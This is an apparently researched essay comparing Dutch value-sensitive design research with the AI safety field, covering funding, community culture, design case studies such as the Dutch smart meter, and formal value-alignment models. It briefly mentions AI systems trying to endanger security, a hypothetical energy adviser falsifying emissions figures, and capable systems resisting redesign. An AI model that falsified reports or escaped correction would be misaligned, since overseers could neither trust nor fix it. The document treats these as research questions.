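The Delft Design for Values Institute opened in March 2017 and involves five faculties. TU Delft's *Joining Design for Values Institute* (2017) lists four research themes: how to put values into operation, how to assess them, how they change over time and how they conflict. In December 2022, the institute announced that the university's board had extended it through 2027, but did not give a budget (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022). One of its four stated ambitions for the period is to win outside research funding, so it probably does more to connect researchers than to fund them.

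Van de Poel's Delft Design for Values Institute does fund small "seed" projects, and AI is one of many subjects it works on. Its *Design for Values Impact Day* (2026) describes a project in which researchers worked with Indigenous organisations and artists on the mining of critical raw materials, and used a language model to help analyse texts. Another project, described in UTN's *Design for Good Influence* and running from 2025 to 2027, is on how AI systems and games can influence people's behaviour without manipulating them. By March 2026 the institute had also set up interest groups on education, design justice, strategic autonomy and the EU's AI Act, and was planning a day with policymakers for that June on subjects such as housing and mental health.

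The institute's founders had already met many of their foreign colleagues. From 14 to 18 November 2016, the Lorentz Center in Leiden hosted a workshop on the future of value-sensitive design, with 41 participants from Europe, North America and Australia. *Introduction to the special issue* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) describes the results, an article on eight "grand challenges" for the method followed by 16 short pieces on theory, methods and applications. The special issue appeared more than four years after the workshop, by which time OpenAI, a start-up with no language model in 2016, had developed GPT-3.

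### Half a billion euros from Brussels

The European Union's contribution was nominally far larger. TU Delft says the European Commission set aside about €500 million of Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research programme, for responsible research and innovation on the basis of the report by Van den Hoven's expert group. The university is describing the influence of one of its own professors. The money was for science in general, and AI could have received only a small part of it.

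Responsible innovation did not get a dedicated programme again in Horizon Europe, which began in 2021. The European Commission has since begun a pilot of "societal readiness" in eight Horizon Europe funding topics and expects about eighteen projects, according to its *Monitoring and Evaluation of the Societal Readiness Pilot*. The pilot seems to descend from responsible innovation, judging by its name and subject.

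The EU funded the Delft philosophers. Grant records on CORDIS, the EU's research database, list publications by Van de Poel and colleagues, including articles in *Philosophical Psychology* and *Science, Technology and Human Values* and work on applying value-sensitive design to AI.

### Philanthropists and payrolls

The best-known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. From January 2024 to about the end of 2025, it gave more than $205 million to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The recipients include non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.

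Donors matter this much partly because, according to Transformer, American federal funding agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. They also pay for much of the training of new researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme's admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

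Companies employ many AI safety researchers, and their salaries don't appear in grant records, so counting grants understates the money spent on safety. The average stipend for a computer science PhD student is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told the site that many researchers think they must join a company to work on the best models. But access varies within companies, according to the article, and some employees report having little more access than academics do.

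### The Alignment Project

The British government entered the field with the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The project started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Besides grants, it offered £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and venture capital for start-ups. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and UKRI, which distributes British public research money, among the backers.

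The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also announces the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round alone awarded more than £27 million.

The UK government told applicants that grants would normally run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the first round works out at about £450,000 per project. This is similar to a large MVI grant, so grant size explains little. The conditions differ far more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Researchers from any discipline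 can apply, but neither question is about whose values a system should serve. An applicant could propose a way to catch the city's energy adviser falsifying the emissions figures, but a study of what tenants think is fair would probably be out of scope.

Both governments, though, justify the spending partly as a way to help people accept new technology. The UK government argued at the launch that solving alignment would remove lack of trust as a barrier to AI adoption. NWO told applicants that early attention to social questions makes innovations more acceptable and prevents expensive repairs.

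| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWO-MVI | Dutch Research Council, often with matching money from companies | About €12 million planned as of 2011 | From 2008 |
| Hybrid Intelligence | Dutch education ministry | €19.0 million | Ten years, awarded in 2019 |
| ESDiT | Dutch education ministry | €17.9 million | Ten years, awarded in 2019 |
| Responsible innovation in Horizon 2020 | European Union | About €500 million, for all of science | 2014–2020 |
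| Coefficient Giving's grants on transformative AI | Private donors | More than $205 million | January 2024 to about the end of 2025 |
| Alignment Project | British government, companies and philanthropies | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | From 2025 |

Coefficient Giving has been spending over $100 million a year, while the two Gravitation grants total about €3.7 million a year. These figures exaggerate the difference between the communities because the Dutch figure leaves out the salaries of permanent university staff, and Coefficient Giving's covers far more than technical alignment research. The EU's half billion would reverse the comparison, but it was not for AI.

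### How the safety community keeps itself going

The most detailed outside study of the safety community is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens.

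The first is online forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums, so the student's worries, career plan and reading have all come from one community.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, also affect what seems worth working on. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer, for example, that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers.

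Ahmed and colleagues also studied the field's prize competitions and its research papers, many of which circulate on its own forums. A prize can attract outsiders, but they have to accept the funder's definition of the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that community-building and research reinforce each other. The community's forums recruit people who produce research, which gives others a reason to join. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to bring the community's ideas to people who make decisions about AI. In 2022, many grants from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund accelerated this process. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the researchers found the community still thriving.

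Ahmed and colleagues describe convincingly how the AI safety field grew, but their account is much weaker evidence that the field is unusual, because they deliberately left out parallel communities. Researchers in value-sensitive design also recruit through workshops and publish together. For example, several organisers of the Leiden workshop also introduced the special issue that came out of it. A study of how people came to believe something also cannot settle whether they are right. Part of the account is now out of date, since governments and large companies pay for work that effective altruists once funded almost alone.

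*Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, builds on the study and traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Contesting AI Safety* criticizes this way of thinking for placing the danger inside the machine, apart from how people use it. Friedman might well have made the same criticism, since value-sensitive design starts with how people use technology.

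### Is the field too closed?

In Transformer, the journalist Ford makes the fullest case that AI safety is too insular. Researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or partners. One example of close institutional ties is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, its founder came from an AI company, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving.

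The main criticism in the article is that ideas don't get enough scrutiny. Many alignment researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods.

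The article also contains the best defence, from Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research. He says that even a fast conference takes about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Most machine-learning researchers, not just those working on safety, now rely on preprints. But a members-only forum may not reach the rest of the field as preprints do.

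The article has drawn little public disagreement. One reader replied on Transformer that the diagnosis was "spot-on" and added that the field also explains itself badly to the public, with too many abstract calculations and too few human stories. Safety researchers had discussed their own failings before. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked researchers what big mistakes their community had made, and told them to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others.

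The Alignment Project is some evidence that the field is opening up, since its grants went to eight countries and its call was open to many disciplines. The rush of applicants to MATS is more ambiguous, because it brings in new people through a programme funded by the same circle of donors.

Delft has a smaller version of the same problem. Van den Hoven initiated NWO-MVI and chaired its programme committee, and TU Delft says that his department has been "exceptionally successful in acquiring funding" from it. This does not point to favouritism, since NWO's 2020 call includes a code on personal interests and the department may have had the most people doing this kind of work. But in a small field, the same people will be founders, committee members and grant winners, regardless of who provides the funding.

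### What the money does to the research

Some effects of funding on research are documented. NWO required ethicists and engineers to work on the same team to get funding. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it describes a direct effect on which questions researchers chose to study.

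The Dutch review also documents pressures in universities. Researchers said they got too little credit for working across disciplines, and that it could even hurt younger colleagues' careers. Academic publishing goals often conflicted with getting results into public use. Engineers working on early-stage technology often did not see why they needed social scientists, and some found the combined approach a burden. The review also found that many programmes do not let researchers change their plans as they learn more, which is awkward for a method that depends on going back and forth between consulting stakeholders and revising the design.

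Other links are plausible but rest on inference:

- A ten-year consortium can afford slow questions, such as how technology changes the meaning of responsibility. It also has to find thesis topics for dozens of PhD students, which favours work that will still be publishable after several years.
- A short grant favours a problem that a small team can finish, and a method or test is easier to finish than a long consultation with residents. MVI's grants were short as well, however, and NWO still managed to require stakeholders.
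- A company payroll favours questions about the company's own models, since its staff can get at them and outsiders often can't. It probably also discourages the question of whether the company should build the model at all.

The causation could also run the other way. A philosopher who wants to study justice will apply to NWO, and an engineer who fears losing control of AI will apply to Coefficient Giving or join a lab. Both would then do work their funder favors, even if the money hadn't changed their minds. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow researchers who moved from one kind of funding to another.

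Nobody seems to have studied the Dutch community the way Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety. *Global challenges, Dutch solutions* comes fairly close, but its subject is how Dutch science policy has dealt with responsibility. It places NWO-MVI in a longer national tradition of research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of science, including genomics. The 2026 review is mostly about how programmes are run. Neither follows a Delft PhD student from the first ethics course to a job, or examines which ideas a design-for-values researcher would find awkward to question. There may be closer studies in the substantial Dutch literature on responsible innovation. Until someone does that work, the safety community will look more closed than the Dutch one partly because researchers have examined it in more detail.

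## Design case studies: how a value becomes a requirement

Even when a funder requires a project to include an ethicist, the team still has to turn a value such as privacy into something an engineer can build. VSD researchers have worked on this step for about three decades, and their design cases are the main evidence of how it works in practice.

### Three kinds of investigation

In the conceptual investigation, VSD researchers work out whom a technology affects, how it might help or harm those people, and what the values at stake mean. In the empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting through interviews, surveys or other social science methods. In the technical investigation, they examine how a technology's existing features support or hinder a value, or design new features that support it. Friedman and colleagues intend the three to inform each other. The team may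 learn from interviews that its definition of privacy was too narrow, or find that a prototype affects someone it had not thought of.

Indirect stakeholders are the easiest to miss. Researchers identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders in a phone app that helped public transport passengers. Another team, studying an app for monitoring teenagers, asked participants to imagine being the parent of a teenager with the app, and then the parent of a teenager whose friend's parents used it. Someone might welcome the app in one role and object to it in the other.

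VSD interviewers typically ask whether a feature is "all right or not all right", and why. They may also change one detail at a time. In a study of online public records, researchers asked how comfortable people were with searches by state, city, neighbourhood and home address. The answers show roughly where a harmless search becomes an intrusion.

Designers have values too. The team behind a computer simulation of land use and transport tended to favor protecting the environment, but it had promised to treat other aims, such as economic development, even-handedly. It therefore scheduled regular design reviews to check that it was keeping the promise.

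The best-known VSD technique for handling conflicts between stakeholders is "value dams and flows". The team first drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams), then favours those remaining options that many people like (the flows). Friedman and several co-authors used this technique at a large software company that wanted a shared store of knowledge and code. Employees had to balance their reputation and privacy against being aware of each other's work. The solution was partly technical, such as the option to post anonymously, and partly managerial, such as a policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

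The dams and flows method effectively gives a determined minority a veto over a feature. That suits software with many optional features. It would work less well for a city choosing a site for wind turbines, because every site may have strong opponents.

### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel proposed a three-level hierarchy in 2013. A value such as privacy is at the top, norms that explain what respecting it means in a particular setting are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. A designer can work downward from the value, or start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for.

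Before going down the hierarchy, the designer must choose a conception of the value, and the choice can change the product. Van de Poel's example is a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs an interface where patients choose what to share and a database that records their choices. If privacy means that information stays within its proper context, so that a doctor may see it but an employer may not, the designer must first establish who may see what and then build those rules into the app.

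Conflicts appear at every level. A lighter car uses less energy but leaves less room for safety features such as airbags. Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with such a conflict between values:

- Put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis.
- Set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all.
- Specify the values differently, in a way that is still adequate, so that the requirements no longer clash.
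- Invent a design that avoids the conflict.

A common scale for comparing values is harder to find than it looks. Van de Poel has pointed out elsewhere that Arrow's impossibility theorem, best known as a result about voting, also applies to design choices. If designers only rank three or more designs from best to worst on each value, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that seem reasonable.

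A different approach is needed when stakeholders disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or how to specify it. They can bargain, but Van de Poel warns that a bargain may suit the powerful and still be morally unacceptable. They can also deliberate, and may agree on requirements while still disagreeing about the reasons for them. A tenant who cares about fairness and an official who cares about re-election might both want the city's energy adviser to show what each plan would cost the poorest households.

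### The Dutch smart meter

A smart meter automatically sends a household's energy readings to the grid operator. Frequent readings reveal details of life at home, such as when people get up and when they are away. EU directives called for such meters in Dutch homes, according to TNO's *Assessment of the implementation regulations for Smart Meters* (2011), commissioned by the economics ministry. The government's original bill made the meter compulsory and refusing it an economic offence.

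In 2008 the Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal test of the smart-metering bill from Tilburg University. *Het wetsvoorstel 'slimme meters'* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2008) tested the bill against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In the Dutch Senate on 7 April 2009, the Socialist senator Reuten noted that the data protection authority had tested the bill only against the Dutch data protection act, and wanted the Senate to test it against Article 8 (Eerste Kamer, 2009). Cuijpers and Koops later recounted that the Senate blocked two smart-metering bills that year.

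Privacy was the main reason but not the only one. TNO also mentions doubts about compulsion and its penalties. According to another Eerste Kamer document, the government itself considered the expected 2% energy saving uncertain, and a recent survey had found no public support for the bill. The doubtful saving made the intrusion on privacy harder to justify, because Article 8 allows the state to interfere with private life only if the interference is necessary for certain purposes. In a 2011 presentation on the lessons of the failed rollout, van Elburg listed both unproven savings and the lack of a pressing social need.

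In February 2011 the Senate passed a revised law. There is no sign that its drafters used Van de Poel's hierarchy, but one can reconstruct a hierarchy from the law by asking what each of its requirements is for. The value they serve is privacy, mostly in the sense of control.

| Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Households decide whether to have a smart meter | The meter is optional, and refusing it is no longer an offence |
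| Households don't have to send data because a previous resident accepted the meter | People who move into a home with a smart meter can have it switched off "administratively" |
| Grid operators take only the readings they need | No continuous readings, only those for billing, for a house move or for necessary technical management |
| Other uses of personal data need the household's agreement | The contract must include permission |

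The requirements come from Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* and van Elburg's presentation, while the norms are a reconstruction. Working upward also exposes a weak requirement in the original plan. Van Elburg observed that the EU's energy services directive did not call for readings every 15 minutes. If these readings were meant to save energy, someone needed to show that they would.

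The revised law let each household choose how to settle the conflict between privacy and saving energy. This specifies privacy as control and accepts that some households will give the grid operator less data. People who agreed with this approach could still disagree about the default. Under the law as passed, people who did nothing could end up sending readings they had never thought about. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, whose criticism Privacy First published, wanted smart metering only for people who had asked for it.

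The smart meter is a good warning about neglected values, as the Delft researchers say, but it doesn't test VSD, because a consumers' association, two legal scholars and the Senate forced the change after the government had drafted its bill. A VSD team would very likely have raised privacy years earlier, since privacy is on Friedman and Kahn's standard list, but the ministry might not have listened.

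### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020 Van de Poel extended to AI an account of how technologies embody values, which he had earlier written with the philosopher Peter Kroes. The account distinguishes embodied values from intended values, which designers aim for, and realised values, which people actually get when they use the technology. A technology embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and if proper use of it promotes the value *because* they did so.

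A sea dike embodies safety. Someone could kill with a bread knife, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers had good intentions. By the same reasoning, one fatal accident does not prove that a self-driving car has an unsafe design, since misuse or a freak situation may have caused the accident.

Each mismatch needs a different fix. If a technology embodies the right value but people don't realise that value in use, they may only need to use the technology differently. If it fails to embody the intended value, designers have to change the design. If it has unforeseen harmful effects, designers may have to add a value to the list.

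The original smart meter bill's intended value was energy saving, but the government could not be sure that the meter embodied it. Privacy became an intended value in 2011, but even then it was not fully realised. In the 2013 master's thesis *Beyond smart meters*, Hillen compared five systems for handling household energy data and found that none met all the legal data protection requirements.

Van de Poel's account also covers rules, because a technology rarely works without them. It breaks a rule into five parts: who it applies to, whether it permits, requires or forbids, what it is about, the conditions, and the penalty. The first Dutch rule was roughly that households must accept a smart meter when the grid operator offers one, or else commit an offence. The revision changed "must" to "may" and removed the penalty, so much of the meter's privacy protection comes from the law rather than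 the device.

AI systems have two further parts: artificial agents, which act and adapt on their own, and norms written in code, which researchers in multi-agent systems had been defining formally for years. An agent that learns may lose a value its designers built in, which Van de Poel calls "disembodying" the value. An agent that picks up all its values from its surroundings embodies none at the start, and may pick up bad ones. Van de Poel's remedy is to limit how the agent can change, or to monitor it and redesign it when necessary. The safety community has a similar worry, that a system may not keep the goals its developers intended. But Van de Poel assumes that people will still be able to redesign the agent, and Bostrom doubted that they could if it were very capable.

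The account is weakest on unintended harm. A recommender system may systematically trap people in filter bubbles without being designed to, so by the account's definition it does not embody that harm. Van de Poel replies that once a harm recurs, the designers have a duty to design against it, and that the system then fails to embody a positive value. This sensibly places responsibility on the designers, but it is less useful to a regulator who must judge a system before its harms appear.

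### What reviewers found in practice

Several reviews have found a large gap between the method and what researchers do. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Of these, 106 applied none of the three investigations, and another 96 only discussed particular values, refined a technique or proposed an extension of VSD. Just 17 developed a technology using all three investigations.

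Even among those 17, only three described a specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but only the software company's project used a structured method to deal with conflicts. Four reported going back and forth between the investigations. All 17 proposed technical measures, which was a condition for inclusion in the list. Eleven chose known features of existing technology, such as encryption for security, relying mostly on the researchers' own knowledge.

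Gerdes and Frandsen's 2023 review of almost three decades of VSD research found that researchers often neglected technical investigations, according to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026). If so, much of the VSD literature stops before a value becomes a requirement.

Cociancig and Heuer's own review is the most useful one on AI. They started with 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and kept 37 that applied at least one VSD investigation to an AI system. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, so they did not find the same neglect of technical work. But many of the studies reported translating values into requirements without describing how the researchers chose among the possible translations.

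Only one of the 37 studies in the review reported repeating a design phase. This count may slightly understate how often designers iterated, since the review also describes projects that tested prototypes on users and refined them, which many designers would call iteration. The count also misses any repetition that researchers didn't report.

Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15. Cociancig and Heuer found that researchers used much the same procedure for a chatbot as for a military drone. But their sample excluded studies that altered VSD or combined it with another method, so it would be missing some of the researchers who adapted the method to AI. The finding therefore partly reflects how they chose the studies.

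The evidence is even thinner in health care. A review of AI research from 2022 and 2023 began with 819 publications and ended with nine, even though it included studies that never mentioned VSD. Six of the nine identified values, and two reached the prototype stage. In one of the best examples, a Danish team designed a tracking app for people with dementia through workshops with 41 participants, including people with dementia, their relatives and care staff. The reviewers concluded that they could not yet recommend wide use of VSD in health AI.

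*Designing value-sensitive AI* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) looked at design processes from both industry and universities, judging each by how comprehensive it was, how much guidance it gave and how sensitive to values its own methods were. Cociancig and Heuer report Sadek and colleagues' criticism that VSD researchers often start from a ready-made list of values instead of asking stakeholders, but they found a more even mix of the two approaches in the 37 AI studies. For instance, welfare mostly came from the literature, while sustainability came more often from stakeholders.

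### Which values count, and who decides?

A common philosophical objection to VSD is that it has no theory of which values count. Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that a team that asks people what they value and designs for their answers risks confusing what people value with what they should value. The VSD founders deliberately left out such a theory because moral philosophers disagree. Van de Poel agrees that a method for people who disagree about values should not be tied to one moral theory.

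Individual projects can still choose an ethical theory. Van Wynsberghe used care ethics to design care robots. Cociancig and Heuer are fairly sceptical about how much this changes. In the studies they read, an explicit theory in practice only replaced VSD's list of values with another list and an order of priority. But *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) reports an experiment in which different ethical theories led people to see a technology differently, and argues for using several theories.

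Using several theories should help a team overlook less, but it gives no guidance when the theories conflict or when stakeholders reject what all of them recommend. Van de Poel's rule that designers should look for values people have *reason* to hold makes this problem more pressing, because somebody has to judge the reasons. He would leave that to collective deliberation, which is reasonable, but the result depends a good deal on who takes part.

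One objection to VSD concerns power. A design team may consult tenants carefully and still answer to a client who can ignore them. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) examines how VSD could take account of power where a technology depends on many separate actors. *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design* (Umbrello, 2022) starts from the observation that most engineers work in organisations that put economic concerns first.

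VSD has some answers. Its researchers have to justify leaving a group out, and they can redesign policies along with the technology, as they did at the software company, but only with the client's permission. The Dutch households got their way because the Senate could block a law, and few users of a commercial product have anything similar.

A related objection is that designers may prefer problems they can solve to the ones that matter. A discussion of one of Van de Poel's lectures, published by the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018), gives an example. A designer can turn animal welfare into requirements for a better battery cage, but someone who cares about chickens might refuse to design one at all. The hierarchy is of little use for that decision unless not building the cage is among the options.

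### When nobody can list the uses

A smart meter has one main purpose and serves an identifiable set of households, whereas a general-purpose AI model may write school essays and help plan heating networks, often for people its developers have never heard of. Umbrello notes that one organisation can design an AI system that spreads around the world, which in effect makes the whole world the stakeholder group.

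A general-purpose model complicates more than the stakeholder list. Norms in Van de Poel's hierarchy depend on context, and such a model is used in many contexts. It is also hard to test which values the model embodies, because embodied values depend on proper use and the model has no single proper use. Van de Poel's 2020 account allows that users who find a new use for a technology and share it are redesigning it. Users of language models do this all the time, so thousands of people may be designing for values the developer knows nothing about.

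There are hardly any cases to learn from. Cociancig and Heuer's review of 37 studies includes a 2019 learning analytics project whose researchers tested and refined prototypes with users, so Umbrello's 2022 claim that researchers had applied VSD to AI only conceptually was too pessimistic. But only one of the 37 studies mentions generative AI, and that study is about recommender systems.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that machine learning calls for a somewhat modified VSD, one that adds design principles specific to AI and begins with an analysis of the context. Umbrello separately recommends the Envisioning Cards, a VSD toolkit of 32 cards that prompt designers to think about stakeholders, time, values and widespread use. The cards are cheap and might well help a team notice something it had missed, but they can't make its list of uses complete. Umbrello calls them only a first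 step.

It seems more promising to split the work between the model's developer and those who build on the model. A city that builds its energy adviser on a general-purpose model knows its tenants, officials and buildings, so it can run an ordinary VSD process and set requirements for the adviser. For example, it might require the adviser to state how every proposed price would affect low-income households. The city could use a method such as Axies to compile a list of values for that one context, which would be more useful to it than a universal list. The model's developer would be responsible for requirements that make sense in nearly every use, such as not deceiving the user.

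The split leaves a gap because the city did not train the model. If the model tends to underrate the interests of people who write poor Dutch, the city can test for this and perhaps filter the results, but it can't easily remove the cause. Even with full access to the model, the task would be hard. The researchers on the learning analytics project found it difficult to connect many different values to choices about an algorithm, and the work takes expertise that many stakeholders lack.

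Monitoring after release also matters more for general-purpose models. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel argues that systems that learn are harder to control than older technology and more prone to unintended effects. People's values can also shift. Google Glass, which had a built-in camera, made people feel watched even when it was not recording, so designers who had thought of privacy only in terms of data had to consider another kind.

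### Why cases rarely show effects

A good case study can show that a team traced a value to a feature, and where it had to use its own judgement. It can also reveal people, such as the bus drivers, and conflicts that nobody had considered. One case is enough to prove that these things are possible.

The evidence that VSD leads to better technology is weak. Van de Poel, who has good reason to be sympathetic to VSD, knows of few good examples in which designers worked with several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. Researchers also have no good method yet for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. Winkler and Spiekermann likewise call for best practices that researchers have evaluated for their long-term effects.

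It is hard to tell whether VSD improves a product, partly because many projects end with a prototype or a list of recommendations, before there is any ordinary use to measure. The researchers who designed the product often evaluate it too. Most importantly, there is usually no version made without VSD to compare it with. In one of the nine health studies, doctors diagnosed melanoma more accurately with AI support than without it, which is evidence that the tool helps but not that interviewing doctors about trust improved it.

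A fair test would give several teams the same brief, have only some of them use VSD, and have outsiders assess the products after a year or two of use without knowing which teams had used it. This would be expensive, and the assessors would still have to decide which values to score, so critics could reopen the argument about theory. Smart meters may offer a cheaper, rougher test, because other countries introduced them too. Comparing complaints, refusals and energy savings between countries might show whether the Dutch rules of 2011 made a difference, although the countries differ in many other ways.

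## Formal theories: norms, rewards and human control

An engineer can use a values hierarchy to trace a requirement for the city's energy adviser back to fairness, but needs a numerical definition of fairness to calculate which of two heating tariffs is fairer. Researchers in both communities have written formal definitions of alignment. A group in Barcelona measures how well a rule fits a value, while researchers in California worked on getting a machine to pursue what a person wants. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that both are called "value alignment", and that many papers don't define the phrase.

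### A value as a preference between states

The Barcelona group works on multi-agent systems, a branch of AI that studies how independent programs and people interact under shared rules. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. They treat a value as a particular agent's preference between states, where the agent may be a person or a program. They write $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$ for how much agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$. The number runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means the two states are equally good. Someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay. That number should not depend on whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

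A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, payday adds a worker's whole salary to the worker's money. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same payday leads to a different state, in which the worker has only 80% of the salary. To find out how well a norm $n$ is aligned with a value, Sierra and colleagues take every path through the world where the norm applies, score each step and average the scores:

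$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{paths}} \; \sum_{d=1}^{\text{length}(p)} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p \in \text{paths}} \text{length}(p)}$$

Here $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step $d$ of path $p$. A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative result means it is misaligned. Subtracting one norm's result from another's shows which is better aligned with the value. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so the researchers suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) adopts these definitions almost unchanged.

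Sierra and colleagues tried the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They compared three norms for taxing the winnings:

| Norm | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 each | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| Progressive tax | 3 each | 4 for the defector, 0 for the other | 3 each |
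| Flat tax of one third | 4 each | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other | 2 each |

They also wrote four formulas for what a player might mean by "equality", ranging from wanting the smallest possible gap to wanting only one's own gain, which hardly counts as equality. They simulated ten-round games over 20,000 random samples. For a player who wanted a smaller gap, the progressive tax was best whenever one side always made the same move and the other moved at random. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both players' winnings by the same proportion. Players who wanted equality only if they didn't lose by it mostly had no preference, but they preferred the progressive tax when their opponent always defected and so earned more than they did.

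The table also shows that under the progressive tax, two cooperators earn 3 each, the same as two defectors. The norm that does best on equality therefore removes the whole gain from cooperating. The calculation doesn't capture this loss because the formula measures only equality here, and the simulated players choose at random whatever the tax. Montes and Sierra (2020), building on an earlier version of the model, took a step toward players who respond to the rules by adding concepts inspired by Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

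### What the Barcelona model assumes

The formula gives every step the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and say that anyone who knows the real probabilities can use them as weights. They also assume that only outcomes matter. A norm that brings about equality by deceiving people would score the same as one that does so openly, unless the modeller includes the deception in the description of the state.

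Combining values or people is harder. One can combine each person's values and then average over people, or combine people's views on each value and then average over values. A plain average gives the same answer either way, but other methods may not. Scores avoid the impossibility result Van de Poel pointed to, which applies to rankings, but only if one person's 0.2 means the same as another's. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that their view of values eventually commits them to values that can be measured against each other.

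They also leave open where the preference numbers come from. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and offered one based on social psychology. That claim is a fairly frank judgement on the earlier paper, which Osman had co-written.

Members of the same Barcelona institute have since connected the mathematics to a design process. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza take their problem from Russell's 2014 essay, which called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values". They relax "provably" to "objectively", meaning that there must be an observable way to tell how far a system is aligned. In their design cycle, stakeholders choose labels such as "safety", and designers translate these into things they can measure, such as the number and severity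 of traffic accidents. The designers then build in rules to promote the chosen ends, and they measure the result. Noriega and Plaza list "value-sensitive" among their design commitments and cite Friedman, so their proposal draws on both traditions.

A VSD researcher would question Noriega and Plaza's assumptions about people. They assume that stakeholders can reach agreement, and they divide stakeholders into owners, builders and users. Indirect stakeholders have no class of their own, though the "users" of a traffic system do include residents who want quiet streets. The proposal also covers only closed online systems, where all activity passes through an interface that can enforce the rules. Such an interface could enforce rules about the tariffs the energy adviser sets, but hardly about how tenants heat their homes.

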